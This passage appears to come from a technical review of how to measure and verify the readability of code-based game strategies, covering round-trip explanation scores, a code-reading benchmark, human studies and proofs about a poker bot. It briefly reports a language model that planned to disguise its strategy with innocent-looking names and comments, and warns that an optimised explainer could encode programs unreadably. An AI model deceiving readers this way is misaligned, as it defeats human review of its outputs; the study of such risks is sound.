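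A person who learned the strategy from this text might send workers across the map. The reconstructor avoided this mistake because it had a list of the available commands, and only one of them fits the phrase about the enemy's direction. The models' instructions also help information pass from the explainer to the reconstructor. The explainer must describe an action in a nested loop as high priority, and the reconstructor must put the highest-priority actions in the innermost loops. The explainer's prompt also states that another language model will rewrite the program from its summary.

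One of the ordinary C programs shows a different problem. The test accepted GPT-4's explanation of what the program was meant to do, although the program does something else. It is meant to print digits of the number e, which is the sum 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + … of reciprocals of factorials, but its `computeE` function adds up the factorials themselves, 1 + 1 + 2 + 6 + …. If a user asks for three digits in base 10, the program prints 1 and 0. GPT-4 explained it as a machine that displays 2.71828…, and the reconstruction does calculate that number. The reconstruction also rejects base 10, which the original accepts. The paper still reports a perfect score for all ten ordinary programs, so the researchers probably tested the reconstruction only in other bases and compared its output with the true digits of e instead of the original's output.

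If the test compares the original program directly with the rebuilt one, a sensible explanation can get a poor score. For example, the CSRO poker bot does not account for there being two cards of each rank. A fair summary is that it estimates its chance of winning from the cards the opponent could hold. A competent reconstructor working from that summary would count the cards correctly. Without the bug, the rebuilt program would sometimes bluff at different times from the original, which would lower the score.

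Other researchers use the same round trip from code to description and back for different purposes. *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tests whether the round trip repairs faulty programs. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses the imperfections of the translation to produce altered versions of a program, and *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) uses the round trip to grade language models. If a round trip can fail because the language model is weak, a low LINT score doesn't necessarily mean that the program is hard to interpret.

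### Does LINT measure interpretability?

The case for LINT depends on using obfuscated programs as a stand-in for programs that are hard to interpret. Padding surely makes a program harder to follow, and LINT detects it. But someone choosing between two code policies needs to know which of two ordinary programs is clearer, and the paper doesn't test LINT's ranking of such programs against human readers' judgments. Bashir and colleagues say that user studies should remain the gold standard.

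One reason to doubt the ranking is that explanations may contain numbers. An explainer could describe the three error terms of the racing-car program in everyday words and repeat the constants that multiply them. The reconstructor could then copy those constants, and the program might score close to 1 even though nobody could explain why they have those values.

The result also depends on what the model already knows. Bashir and colleagues point out that it may know far more about real-time strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program. It may also fail on an unfamiliar language that a human expert reads easily. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) also suspect that when a language model in one system explains policies written as polynomial equations, the explanations come from its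 knowledge of the task, not from the equations.

Bashir and colleagues checked for this in MicroRTS by asking a language model to write a good program for the same map without any explanation, and keeping the best of five attempts. That program matched the original's results against 42% of the opponents, compared with 84% for the reconstructions, so the explanations did convey information about these strategies. There was no such check for the C programs, and GPT-4 needs little explanation to write some of them, such as one that prints prime numbers.

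The LINT score would probably become less useful if a search optimised for it. Bashir and colleagues warn that the explainer might then ignore the restrictions and pass on the program in a form no person would understand. They compare LINT with BLEU, a machine translation score that is also useful for evaluation but not as a goal. A search could also favour programs whose comments describe the code in detail, which would help the reconstructor even if the strategy became no simpler.

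Scores from different years aren't comparable either, unless researchers keep using the same model. A newer model would probably recognise more of the useless lines in a padded program, so the program's score would rise even though its code hadn't changed.

### Time and size instead of a reader

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure interpretability without a reader. They object that language models are too slow for experiments with thousands of policies. They also wrongly describe LINT as based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. Their method builds on Lipton's notion of simulatability. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action to estimate the effort of working it out, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it.

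These figures depend heavily on the software. In the 2024 paper, Kohler and colleagues turned decision trees into Python programs. The programs took 79 microseconds per action on average, while the original trees took 236 in a standard machine-learning library. Both made essentially the same decisions, so the difference in speed had nothing to do with interpretability.

The later method removes much of this problem by "unfolding" each policy, which means rewriting it as plain Python that carries out every operation in sequence. One example drives a car out of a valley. The engine is too weak to climb straight out, so the car has to rock back and forth. If x is the car's position and v its velocity, the unfolded policy computes three numbers:

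push left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

don't push = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630

push right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

It then takes the action with the highest value. When the car is at rest at x = −0.5, the values are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it pushes right. If the car is rolling left at v = −0.02, the values are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. A reader who tries a few more cases will notice that the policy mostly pushes in the direction the car is already moving, which builds momentum.

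Neither time nor size can measure that insight. Replacing the nine constants with arbitrary numbers of the same length would leave the policy's size unchanged and its running time about the same, but the policy might no longer have an idea behind it. A smaller size in bytes can even mean worse code, because cutting every variable name to a single letter shrinks the file and usually makes it harder to read.

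Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 policies to imitate neural networks on control problems, simulated robots and Atari games, all with a single agent. The policies were linear formulas like the one above, decision trees, trees whose tests combine several measurements, and small neural networks. Trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by running time. But a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size, because a tree can be long even though each decision uses only one path through it.

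The researchers take both results as support for their method. The ranking by time matches earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations, and the ranking by size fits Lipton's point that a compact network can be easier to take in than a very deep tree. But since the researchers would have accepted either ranking, these matches are only mild evidence that the measures are right.

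Loops are a further difficulty, which matters for CSRO. Kohler and colleagues note that the unfolded size of a policy can change from step to step if the length of a loop depends on the situation. The six-line rock-paper-scissors program goes through the opponent's history three times, once each for rock, paper and scissors. That takes three comparisons in round 2 and 2,697 in round 900. By both measures, the program would become far less interpretable during a match, although its rule stays the same.

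### Depth limits and readability metrics

Many researchers limit the size of the program instead of measuring its interpretability. *Scheduling That Speaks* limits programs in its scheduling method, ProRL, to a depth of 4, so a decision can pass through at most four if-else conditions. The paper sets this limit because "large programs are hard for humans to understand". It also proves, under certain assumptions, that an upper bound on the loss from using a program instead of an ideal policy shrinks exponentially as depth increases. Stricter limits may therefore reduce performance.

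A depth limit is easy to apply and prevents very long chains of conditions, but it doesn't limit what a single condition contains. Each condition in ProRL contains six constants, so a full program of depth 4 has 15 conditions and 90 constants. In a general language such as Python, a depth limit constrains complexity even less, because one condition can call a function that contains a neural network.

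Counting the nodes of a decision tree has the opposite weakness, because it exaggerates the effort of predicting one action. A balanced tree with 127 nodes reaches any decision after six questions, so the node count reflects only the effort of reading the whole tree.

Software engineers have worked on the same problem for longer. *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (Buse and Weimer, 2010) predicts people's readability ratings from features of the text such as line length. Bashir and colleagues cite *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino and others, 2021) for the finding that no existing metric measured understanding effectively. They contrast this with their own encouraging results and suggest trying language models on ordinary code as well.

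The contrast is weaker evidence for LINT than it looks, because the two studies used different tests. Scalabrino's group compared metrics with how well developers understood code, while Bashir and colleagues compared LINT with padding they had added themselves. The older metrics might also do well on the padding test, since many of them vary with length and clutter.

### How to answer CSRO's question

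Researchers could apply LINT to CSRO's programs with little new work. One language model would explain the rock-paper-scissors program, another would rebuild it from the explanation, and the original and rebuilt programs would each play the 43 competition bots. The second model may already know how to write a committee of predictors, since the design was known from the competitions, so the experiment would also need a program written without the explanation to show how much the model can guess. A second run with all comments and docstrings removed would show whether the explanation was based on the code or copied from the comments. For the poker bot, the comments might even lower the score, because an explainer that relied on the docstring would describe a "bravery" parameter that doesn't exist.

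An explainer that receives only a neural policy's weights will almost certainly fail, but people usually study these policies by watching them play. A fairer comparison with code would first give the explainer match records for both kinds of policy, then the source code or the weights. The improvement after the second step would show how much the code adds to what anyone could learn by watching.

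## Do readers predict correctly what a code strategy will do?

A more direct way to test whether a program is readable is to show someone the code, describe a situation and ask what the program will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim called this forward simulation. Unlike LINT, it doesn't require anyone to explain or rebuild the program, and the answers are easy to check by running the code. Researchers have tested language models this way on real game strategies. Experiments with people have mostly used simpler things than programs, such as a price formula or a decision tree.

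### A reading test for language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner designed SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation) to test whether language models can predict a strategy's behaviour from its source code. The benchmark contains 239 programs from the Axelrod library, each between 23 and 278 lines long, that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The model is given one program and must predict whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran every program against such an opponent to get the correct answers.

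Each program comes in three versions. The original keeps its comments and names. The masked version removes comments and docstrings and replaces the class name, which in this library is usually the strategy's name, with a neutral label. The scrambled version also replaces the names of functions, variables and parameters with meaningless strings.

Ten of the 12 models answered each question twice, once immediately and once after reasoning step by step. The other two, including o4-mini, are reasoning models, which reason this way without being told to. The table shows the accuracy of six models, with o4-mini's results in the step-by-step columns.

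| Model | Original, immediate answer | Original, step by step | Masked, step by step | Scrambled, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24B) | 40.2% | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4% | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.2% | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| o4-mini | – | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |

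Reasoning step by step raised the accuracy of all ten models on all three versions of the programs. The weakest models gained the most, and Mistral Small's score on the original versions almost doubled. This suggests that the models were following the code rather than only recognising it, since recognition alone shouldn't need many steps.

Scrambling the names inside the code made the models' predictions less accurate, but masking the comments and the strategy's name had almost no effect. With step-by-step reasoning, the ten models averaged 82.5% on the original programs, 82.2% on the masked ones and 76.3% on the scrambled ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that scrambling had only a minor effect. That is fair for GPT-4.1, which lost 1.3 points, and for o4-mini, which fell from 88.0% to 84.2%, a difference of about nine programs. But GPT-4.1 Nano lost 13 points.

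### How good is 88%?

Accuracy is hard to judge unless we know how well someone could score without reading the code. If 80% of the programs cooperate, a model that always predicts cooperation scores 80%. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's summary of the dataset lists how many strategies use random numbers and how long the programs are, but not how many cooperate. Anyone with the library could find out quickly by running the programs.

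Mistral Small's 40.2% is lower than the roughly 50% a coin toss would score. The model may have nearly always given the same answer, which was right for about 40% of the programs. Always giving the opposite answer would then score about 60%, and o4-mini would have avoided roughly 70% of the mistakes that answer would make. If a constant answer would instead score 80%, o4-mini avoided fewer than 40% of the mistakes that answer would make.

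The question is also narrow, because a reader only has to work out whether the program defects without provocation in the first ten rounds. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both cooperate with a constant cooperator, as does every other strategy that never defects first, so a reader who confuses these strategies with one another still gets full marks. A program that first defects in round 11 also counts as cooperative.

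Models were significantly less accurate on the 85 strategies that use random numbers than on the 154 that don't. This may be partly due to the answer key. A strategy that cooperates with probability 0.95 in every round has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of cooperating ten times in a row. If the key comes from a single match, as the paper's description suggests, a reader who understands this strategy perfectly will still be wrong about 40% of the time. Asking for the probability would be a fairer test.

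The models may also be predicting from memory, since they may have seen many of these programs in training, along with descriptions of how they play. The Axelrod library is public, and *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about the revived tournament, counts more than 40 pieces of research that have used it and 279 copies by other programmers on GitHub. Scrambling hides the names but leaves the structure intact, and about 2% of the scrambled programs still contained traces of the strategy's original name. The problem of training data, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner raise for strategies that models write, applies just as much when models read them.

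*When Names Disappear* (2025) found that removing names from ordinary programs made language models worse at predicting their output on two datasets, even though the programs run the same way without them. The paper concludes that such tests partly measure memorised patterns. In one of its examples, a model summarises the purpose of a program with its original names but describes it line by line without them.

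Researchers could test whether a model reads the code or remembers the strategy by altering familiar strategies so that the right answer changes. For example, they could make tit-for-tat defect in round 7 even if the opponent has always cooperated. A model that only recognised tit-for-tat would wrongly predict cooperation in that round.

SPARC tested models from 2025 and earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. Newer models solved many of the equivalence problems that o4-mini had failed, so they would probably also score higher on SPARC, at least on the deterministic strategies. It is less clear whether they could predict the moves of a CSRO program, because both published CSRO programs are longer than anything in SPARC and choose each move using running totals from the whole match.

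### People who could see the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether transparency helps people use a model and notice its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a formula. The simpler version adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. A longer version uses eight features instead of two. Some participants could see the numbers in the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

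The first experiment had 1,250 participants. For each apartment, those given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions, and in this sense the short, visible formula was more interpretable. People who could see all eight features and their weights were the worst, so showing more of a model can make it harder to predict.

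Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it better. Those who saw the short formula followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw only the output of the long one. On average, people in every group would have made better estimates by copying the model.

The last apartment tested whether people would correct a mistake by the formula. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

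In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they knew there would be a model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the disadvantage returned, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed most of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula's details distracted people from the apartment, and that people noticed the price was absurd once something made them look at the apartment.

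A price formula is much simpler than a game strategy, but the distinction between predicting a decision and judging it also applies to code. Someone reading the CSRO poker bot could work through its calculation and correctly predict a fold without asking whether folding makes sense with that hand. Following the arithmetic takes so much attention that the fold can seem justified once the reader has predicted it correctly.

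The participants were members of the public making routine estimates, while the researchers were using the formula to look for a failure. They saw its large weight on bathrooms, worked out what kind of apartment would make it go wrong, and used such an apartment to test the participants. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. A visible formula therefore helps someone who is searching for a failure, but the experiments show that it may make people who aren't searching less likely to notice one.

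### People who checked rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave people a task closer to checking a strategy. STL is signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. The 62 participants saw the starting position of a grid-based capture-the-flag game and a set of rules for the blue team, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win.

To win, blue has to avoid the red players, reach the flag and bring it home. Suppose the rules are that blue must never touch red during the first 20 steps and must reach the flag within that time. A reader can easily imagine a winning plan that follows these rules. But a plan can also follow them and fail, because they don't require blue to bring the flag home, so the correct answer is that the rules are invalid.

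Participants chose between three answers: valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy the rules, and invalid because some plan that satisfies them loses. On average, they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would score 33%, and answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid.

Most people leaned towards calling the rules valid, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. People said they preferred the rules as English text, but presenting them as text or as a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty.

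The 13 participants familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) scored only a little higher than the others, and they were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. The group was small, and such experts don't normally check rules by hand, but the result casts doubt on relying on a specialist's assurance alone.

Practice doesn't seem to solve the problem quickly either. In a follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (*STL*, 2024) compared ordinary participation with active learning, a standard teaching method, and with active learning plus feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

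These rules were not strategies, because a rule set can allow many different plans. The task is therefore more like checking a claim about all possible opponents than predicting a program's next move. Checking such a claim can be much harder. For example, the next move of the six-line rock-paper-scissors program is easier to work out than its weakness.

Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

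### Rule-based partners in Hanabi

Games in which people and computers cooperate offer another test, because a good partner has to be predictable. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give each other limited hints to try to lay down cards in the right order. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two partners. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play is a neural network trained to cooperate with partners it didn't train with. The players didn't know which was which.

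The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly all the survey measures, which covered trust, teamwork and how well they understood their partner. The researchers had expected people to prefer Other-Play, because its training was meant to suit new partners.

This is good evidence that people can value a rule-based partner for reasons the score doesn't measure. But people never saw SmartBot's rules and could learn about it only from its moves, so the result isn't evidence about readable code. The survey also measured how well people felt they understood their partner and didn't test their predictions. Because the study used only one bot of each kind, people may have preferred SmartBot for its particular habits rather than for being rule-based.

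### Decision-tree partners in Overcooked

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, showed people their partner's policy. Fifty people played versions of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups. Some had a partner controlled by a decision tree, which selected actions such as fetching an onion based on the state of the kitchen. One group could also edit the tree between games.

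A tree like this is close to code, because a programmer could rewrite it directly as nested if-else statements. To make it readable, Paleja and colleagues used questions about things a player can see, made each action cover a whole errand instead of a single step, and used an algorithm to remove branches that the policy can never reach. But a branch can end in several possible actions with different probabilities, so even a reader who follows the right branch may be unable to say exactly what the partner will do. The researchers kept this randomness because trees without it didn't learn to play as well.

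Teams with black-box partners scored higher than teams with tree partners. People who could edit the tree did better than people who could only look at it. All of these teams did worse than a simple hand-written heuristic for collaborating. In one kitchen, two programs written to share ingredients scored 408 together, whereas two that worked separately scored 306.

The black-box partners may have done better because trees were harder to train, which could have made the tree partners weaker players. Their lead therefore doesn't show that seeing a policy is harmful. Comparing the people who could edit a tree with those who could only look at it is more useful, because both groups had the same kind of partner. This comparison supports the claim that people can repair a readable policy, though they could have done so by trial and error, without being able to predict what their changes would do.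 The study divided only 50 people among its groups, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

### When names contradict the code

Readers of real programs rely on names and comments, and these can be wrong. The function below has the name and docstring of tit-for-tat but the code of grim trigger.

```python
def tit_for_tat(opponent_moves):
    """Copy the opponent's last move."""
    return "D" if "D" in opponent_moves else "C"
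```

A reader who trusts the label wrongly predicts six of the strategy's ten moves against an opponent who defects only in round 3. SPARC's question would not reveal this reader's mistake.

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) points out that a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether misleading names confuse readers or push them towards the behaviour the names describe. The paper therefore tests whether language models' errors go in the direction that the names suggest. In the example, a model that predicted exactly tit-for-tat's ten moves would probably have followed the name, while a different set of wrong moves would look more like confusion.

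This distinction matters for SPARC, whose scrambled names are uninformative but not false. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites earlier work on small code models in which misleading names did more damage than random strings. In its own case study, Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, turned obfuscated programs back into readable code, and names that were wrong but plausible survived. Anyone reading the cleaned-up code would have less reason to doubt the false names, because the program around them is tidy. One case study can't show how often this happens, or whether other models do the same.

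Misleading names can lead people to misread code with confidence. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) treats this as a known human failing and examines whether language models share it. It compares people and models on obfuscated programs and finds that reasoning models tend to have trouble with the tasks that people find hard. Accuracy depended little on how far a new name was from the original in meaning, but models made more high-confidence errors when the renamed parts disrupted their reading. The paper attributes these errors to the names rather than to trouble following the program's structure. As with the experts in the capture-the-flag study, confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

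The danger is greater when someone wants to mislead readers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print a strategy written by a language model that had planned to disguise it with harmless-looking names and comments. False text can also arise by accident, as with the poker bot's missing "bravery" parameter.

A simple precaution is to read a strategy twice, first with neutral names and no comments, and then as written. If the two readings lead to different predictions for a situation, the comments or names may describe something the code doesn't do, and running the program on that situation will show what it does. Neutral names make the first reading harder, as the scrambled programs in SPARC show, but hiding the comments adds much less difficulty.

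## What can tests and proofs establish about a code strategy?

Reading a strategy with and without its comments can reveal where the comments and code disagree, but someone still has to find out how the program plays. A test runs the program in chosen situations, while a proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, including those nobody has tried. Hennes and colleagues call the reasoning in their programs "transparent and verifiable", but they report no proofs and no tests of the claims in the docstrings.

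### Checking a program against its docstring

The following procedure turns a docstring into a set of tests.

1. Split the docstring into separate claims. One sentence may contain both a true claim and a false one.
2. Turn each claim into a property that a test could show to be false. If no result would count against a claim, set it aside as praise.
3. Delete the comments and docstrings, replace suggestive names, and have a person or language model that hasn't seen the original describe the code.
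4. Compare this description with the docstring. Anything that appears in only one of them needs a test.
5. Run the program against opponents chosen to make the claim fail.
6. Delete the component that the claim credits, and see whether the play changes.

The main docstring of the CSRO poker bot splits into four claims.

| Claim | Property to test |
|---|---|
| A single "bravery" parameter controls the strategy | Past hands affect play only through one number |
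| The parameter responds to the opponent's passivity and aggression | An opponent who folds more often faces more bluffs |
| The strategy changes over time | The same cards and betting can lead to different actions later in the match |
| Learning opponents find the bot hard to model | After a stated number of hands, a named learning program still predicts the bot's actions badly |

The last claim can't be tested until someone supplies the missing numbers. Step 4 singles out the first claim because a description written from the bare code would mention separate counts of the opponent's replies but not bravery.

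### Testing for a "bravery" parameter

Anyone who reads the code can see that the parameter doesn't exist, but a test can also rule it out from the bot's moves alone. Take two fresh copies of the bot and give each the records of three finished hands. In every hand, both players checked in the first round, the bot opened the second round with a raise, and the opponent folded. The shared card was a Queen in copy A's records and a King in copy B's. Now put each copy in the same position with a Jack, once with each shared card. Working through the code by hand gives these moves:

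| | Shared card is a Queen | Shared card is a King |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | raises | checks |
| Copy B | checks | raises |

The three folds raise the bot's estimate that the opponent will fold from 0.33 to 0.67, which is above the 0.615 threshold for bluffing with the Jack. The estimate for the other shared card stays at 0.33.

Suppose a single bravery number did control the bot, and the bot bluffed whenever that number passed a threshold for the situation. Copy A bluffs only with the Queen, so the Queen's threshold must be lower than the King's. Copy B bluffs only with the King, which requires the opposite. No code that follows this rule could therefore produce these four moves.

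### Deleting the "most critical" expert

According to the docstring of the rock-paper-scissors program, `meta_imitation` is its most critical expert. If that is right, deleting this expert should lower the program's score more than deleting any of the other 31. Deleting an expert takes a one-line edit, because the program builds its tables of scores and predictions from the list of experts.

Deleting `meta_imitation` might change nothing even if the idea behind it is valuable, because five other experts usually make the same predictions. A better experiment compares four versions: the full program, one without `meta_imitation`, one without the five similar experts, and one without all six. If only the last version plays worse, the idea matters but `meta_imitation` isn't critical.

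Chance also affects the scores. Against an opponent who plays at random, the score of a 1,000-round match has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 2/3), or about 26 points. If the noise is similar against other opponents, then after 100 matches against each of the 43 competition bots, the difference between two versions' average scores would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. Starting both versions from the same random seed doesn't remove this noise. The expert draws a random number whenever its table has a prediction, even if there is no tie to break, so deleting the expert shifts all the later draws.

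### A proof that the poker bot never folds a pair

Leduc poker has only two cards of each rank, so if the bot's card matches the shared card, the opponent can't have a pair. The bot's hand is then unbeatable, and the code never gives away the pot by folding it.

1. The program removes the bot's card and the shared card from the list of cards the opponent might hold. If the bot has a pair, this removes both cards of that rank, so every card left gives the opponent an unpaired hand.

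2. The ranking function gives a pair at least 4 and an unpaired hand at most 3. The bot therefore counts a win against every card on the list.

3. The opponent's actions change the weights of these cards, but only by multiplying them by positive numbers. The bot wins against all of the weight, however it is spread, so its equity is 1.

4. Folding is worth 0. If the pot holds P chips and a call costs c, calling is worth 1 × (P + c) − c = P. The pot always holds at least the two antes, so P is at least 2.

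5. The bot chooses the action with the highest value, and the rules allow a call whenever they allow a fold. The bot therefore never folds a pair.

The proof applies to every opponent, because nothing the opponent does can change the result. It also holds despite the bot's faulty card counting, which changes the weights but keeps them positive. Rounding doesn't affect the result either, because the code adds the same probabilities in the same order to both totals before dividing one by the other.

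The proof assumes that the game reports the cards correctly and that the program finishes without an error. The second assumption is needed because a program that never returns a wrong answer could still crash or run forever.

A little more algebra gives a stronger result. If p is the bot's estimate that the opponent will fold, a raise of 4 chips with a pair is worth

pP + (1 − p)(P + 4) = P + 4(1 − p)

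The estimate is always below 1 because the bot's counts start with an imaginary call and an imaginary raise. Raising is therefore always worth more than calling, so the bot raises with every pair whenever the rules allow it. If it checks or calls in the second round when it could have raised, the opponent can infer that it doesn't have a pair.

### Other ways to check the same property

A unit test checks one case. For example, it might deal the bot a King when the shared card is also a King, have the opponent raise, and report an error if the bot folds. Such a test runs almost instantly and can catch a mistake in a later edit, but it doesn't check how the bot plays a pair of Queens.

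In a property-based test, the programmer states a property the code should have, and the computer generates thousands of random cases that might break it. If 10,000 independent cases pass, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That bound applies only to cases generated in the same way. An opponent looking for a weakness doesn't choose moves at random, and may be able to trigger a rare failure in every match.

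Symbolic checking replaces particular numbers with symbols and uses a solver to check whether any allowed values break the property. For step 4 of the proof, the solver checks whether (P + c) − c can be zero or less when P is positive, which covers infinitely many pots at once. The method gets harder as loops and histories grow, so checkers often limit their length, and the result then applies only up to that limit.

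A run-time monitor checks each action just before it takes effect. This one replaces a forbidden fold with a call:

```python
def guarded_act(bot, obs):
    action = bot.act(obs)
    hand = obs["player_view"]["hand"]
    shared = obs["public_state"]["public_card"]
    if action == "FOLD" and hand == shared:
        return "CALL"
    return action
```

The monitor doesn't depend on the bot's internals, so it works equally well for a neural policy. But it can only prevent mistakes that are recognisable when the bot acts, and it needs a safe action to substitute. A bot may lose slowly over a whole match without making any single move that a monitor could reject.

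### A claim with no short proof

A short proof gives only a very weak bound on the poker bot's average loss over 100 hands if the bound must hold against every possible opponent, including ones that adapt. A player can put at most 13 chips into a hand (an ante of 1, two raises of 2 and two raises of 4), so the bot can't lose more than 1,300 chips in total.

A much lower figure is hard to prove because the opponent can give up chips early to change the bot's estimates, then profit from the changed estimates later. The bot counts the opponent's folds and other replies to its raises separately in 16 situations. Even if the opponent answers only one raise per hand, these counts can have more than 10³⁰ possible combinations by the end of the match. The proof about pairs avoids this problem because none of these counts affect whether the bot folds a pair.

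A computer could find a cautious upper bound on the bot's average loss by considering an imaginary opponent that can set all the bot's estimates before every hand without giving up any chips. The search is finite because the estimates matter only where they change one of the bot's moves. If this opponent can win at most v chips per hand on average, no real opponent can average more than 100v chips over a 100-hand match. The bound might be far too high, because a real opponent has to give up chips to change the estimates. Training an opponent against the bot would give a lower bound on how much the best opponent could win on average.

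### Proofs for extracted policies

Researchers proved properties of code policies before language models began writing such code. Verma and colleagues proved that their racing program accelerates smoothly. If recent engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration command changes by at most 0.49 from one step to the next.

Simple arithmetic gives a total close to this figure, about 0.48. The term for the rate of change can contribute 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.29. Switching between the target speeds of 0.44 and 0.40 adds about 3.97 × 0.04, or 0.16, and the other terms add about 0.03. Verma and colleagues also proved limits on the size of the commands, but call them "not very useful" in this simulator, which cuts off extreme commands anyway.

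A proof can also reveal errors that tests miss. Bastani and colleagues built a toy version of Pong in which a ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen and off a paddle at the bottom, and the player loses if the paddle misses. Their VIPER method, which imitates a trained network, produced a 31-node decision tree that played perfectly in tests.

To cover all the starting positions, the researchers tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from each new position, so the player never loses. The tree's decisions and the ball's movement both follow linear formulas within each of a limited number of cases, so the researchers could write the claim as one large formula and use a solver, Z3, to search for values that violate it.

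Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The researchers could fix this either by adding a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer move or by making the paddle longer. With either change, the solver proved in just under five seconds that the player never loses. The original network didn't fail from the same start, but the researchers could not tell whether it would fail from others.

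That uncertainty is a general problem, because a proof about an extracted program doesn't carry over to the network it imitates. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by running the program and the network together. In their main example, a controller has to keep a pendulum balanced upright. The pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright and must never reach 90. Their search produced a one-line program:

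action = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity

If the pendulum leans right and is moving right, the program pushes left. The researchers looked for a set of states that contains every allowed starting state and no unsafe ones, and that the pendulum never leaves while the program controls it. Finding such a set, called an inductive invariant, proves that the pendulum will stay safe indefinitely. If the proof fails, the method uses the failure to search for a better program.

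While the system runs, the network chooses the actions as long as the next state will stay inside the invariant set. Otherwise the program takes over as a proven fallback. This run-time monitor typically slowed the system by only a few percent, and in the pendulum simulations the program never had to take over. The guarantee applies to the equations Zhu and colleagues used for the pendulum, which include approximations. In a game, the invariant would also have to hold against every move the opponent could make.

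A more recent paper, *Scheduling That Speaks*, uses the word "verification" much more loosely. An appendix argues that programs can offer formal proofs, but its example is a plot made with t-SNE, a method that draws points with many measurements on a flat map. The researchers plotted 20,000 sampled pairs of states and actions, and the policy's three scheduling rules formed clear clusters. The plot may help a reader see the policy's structure, but it doesn't rule out any behaviour.

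A proof about the same program can be short. The program's opening condition selects a rule called MWR (most work remaining) if a weighted sum is positive. The input ST, which measures how unequal the remaining operation times are, has a weight of −1.84 in that sum, so raising ST alone can never make the program switch to MWR.

### How do neural networks compare?

Bastani and colleagues also measured how far a game state can shift before a policy changes its action. For a 769-node tree that plays Atari Pong from a list of positions and speeds, the calculation took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took 12 to 649 seconds for four of these states on a separately trained network, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

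The difference comes largely from the number of cases. Each unit in a typical network is either on or off, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, each with its own linear formula. The 31-node tree for toy Pong has only 16 leaves, and so 16 cases. Larger trees lose some of this advantage. A tree of 7,967 nodes, made with a simpler copying method, took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

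A policy that is easy to verify can still be impossible for a person to follow. Kohler and colleagues point out that people can't work through the calculations of a deep VIPER tree, even though a computer can always list the rules that led to an action.

These results favour small, regular structures more than code in general. A network with a few units can be easier to verify than a long Python program. The CSRO rock-paper-scissors program has loops, random choices and tables that grow during the match, all of which make symbolic checking harder. Verifiers for networks have also improved since 2018, so the old running times are a poor guide to what is possible now. None of these published proofs, for trees or networks, establishes a limit on how much an adaptive opponent can win.

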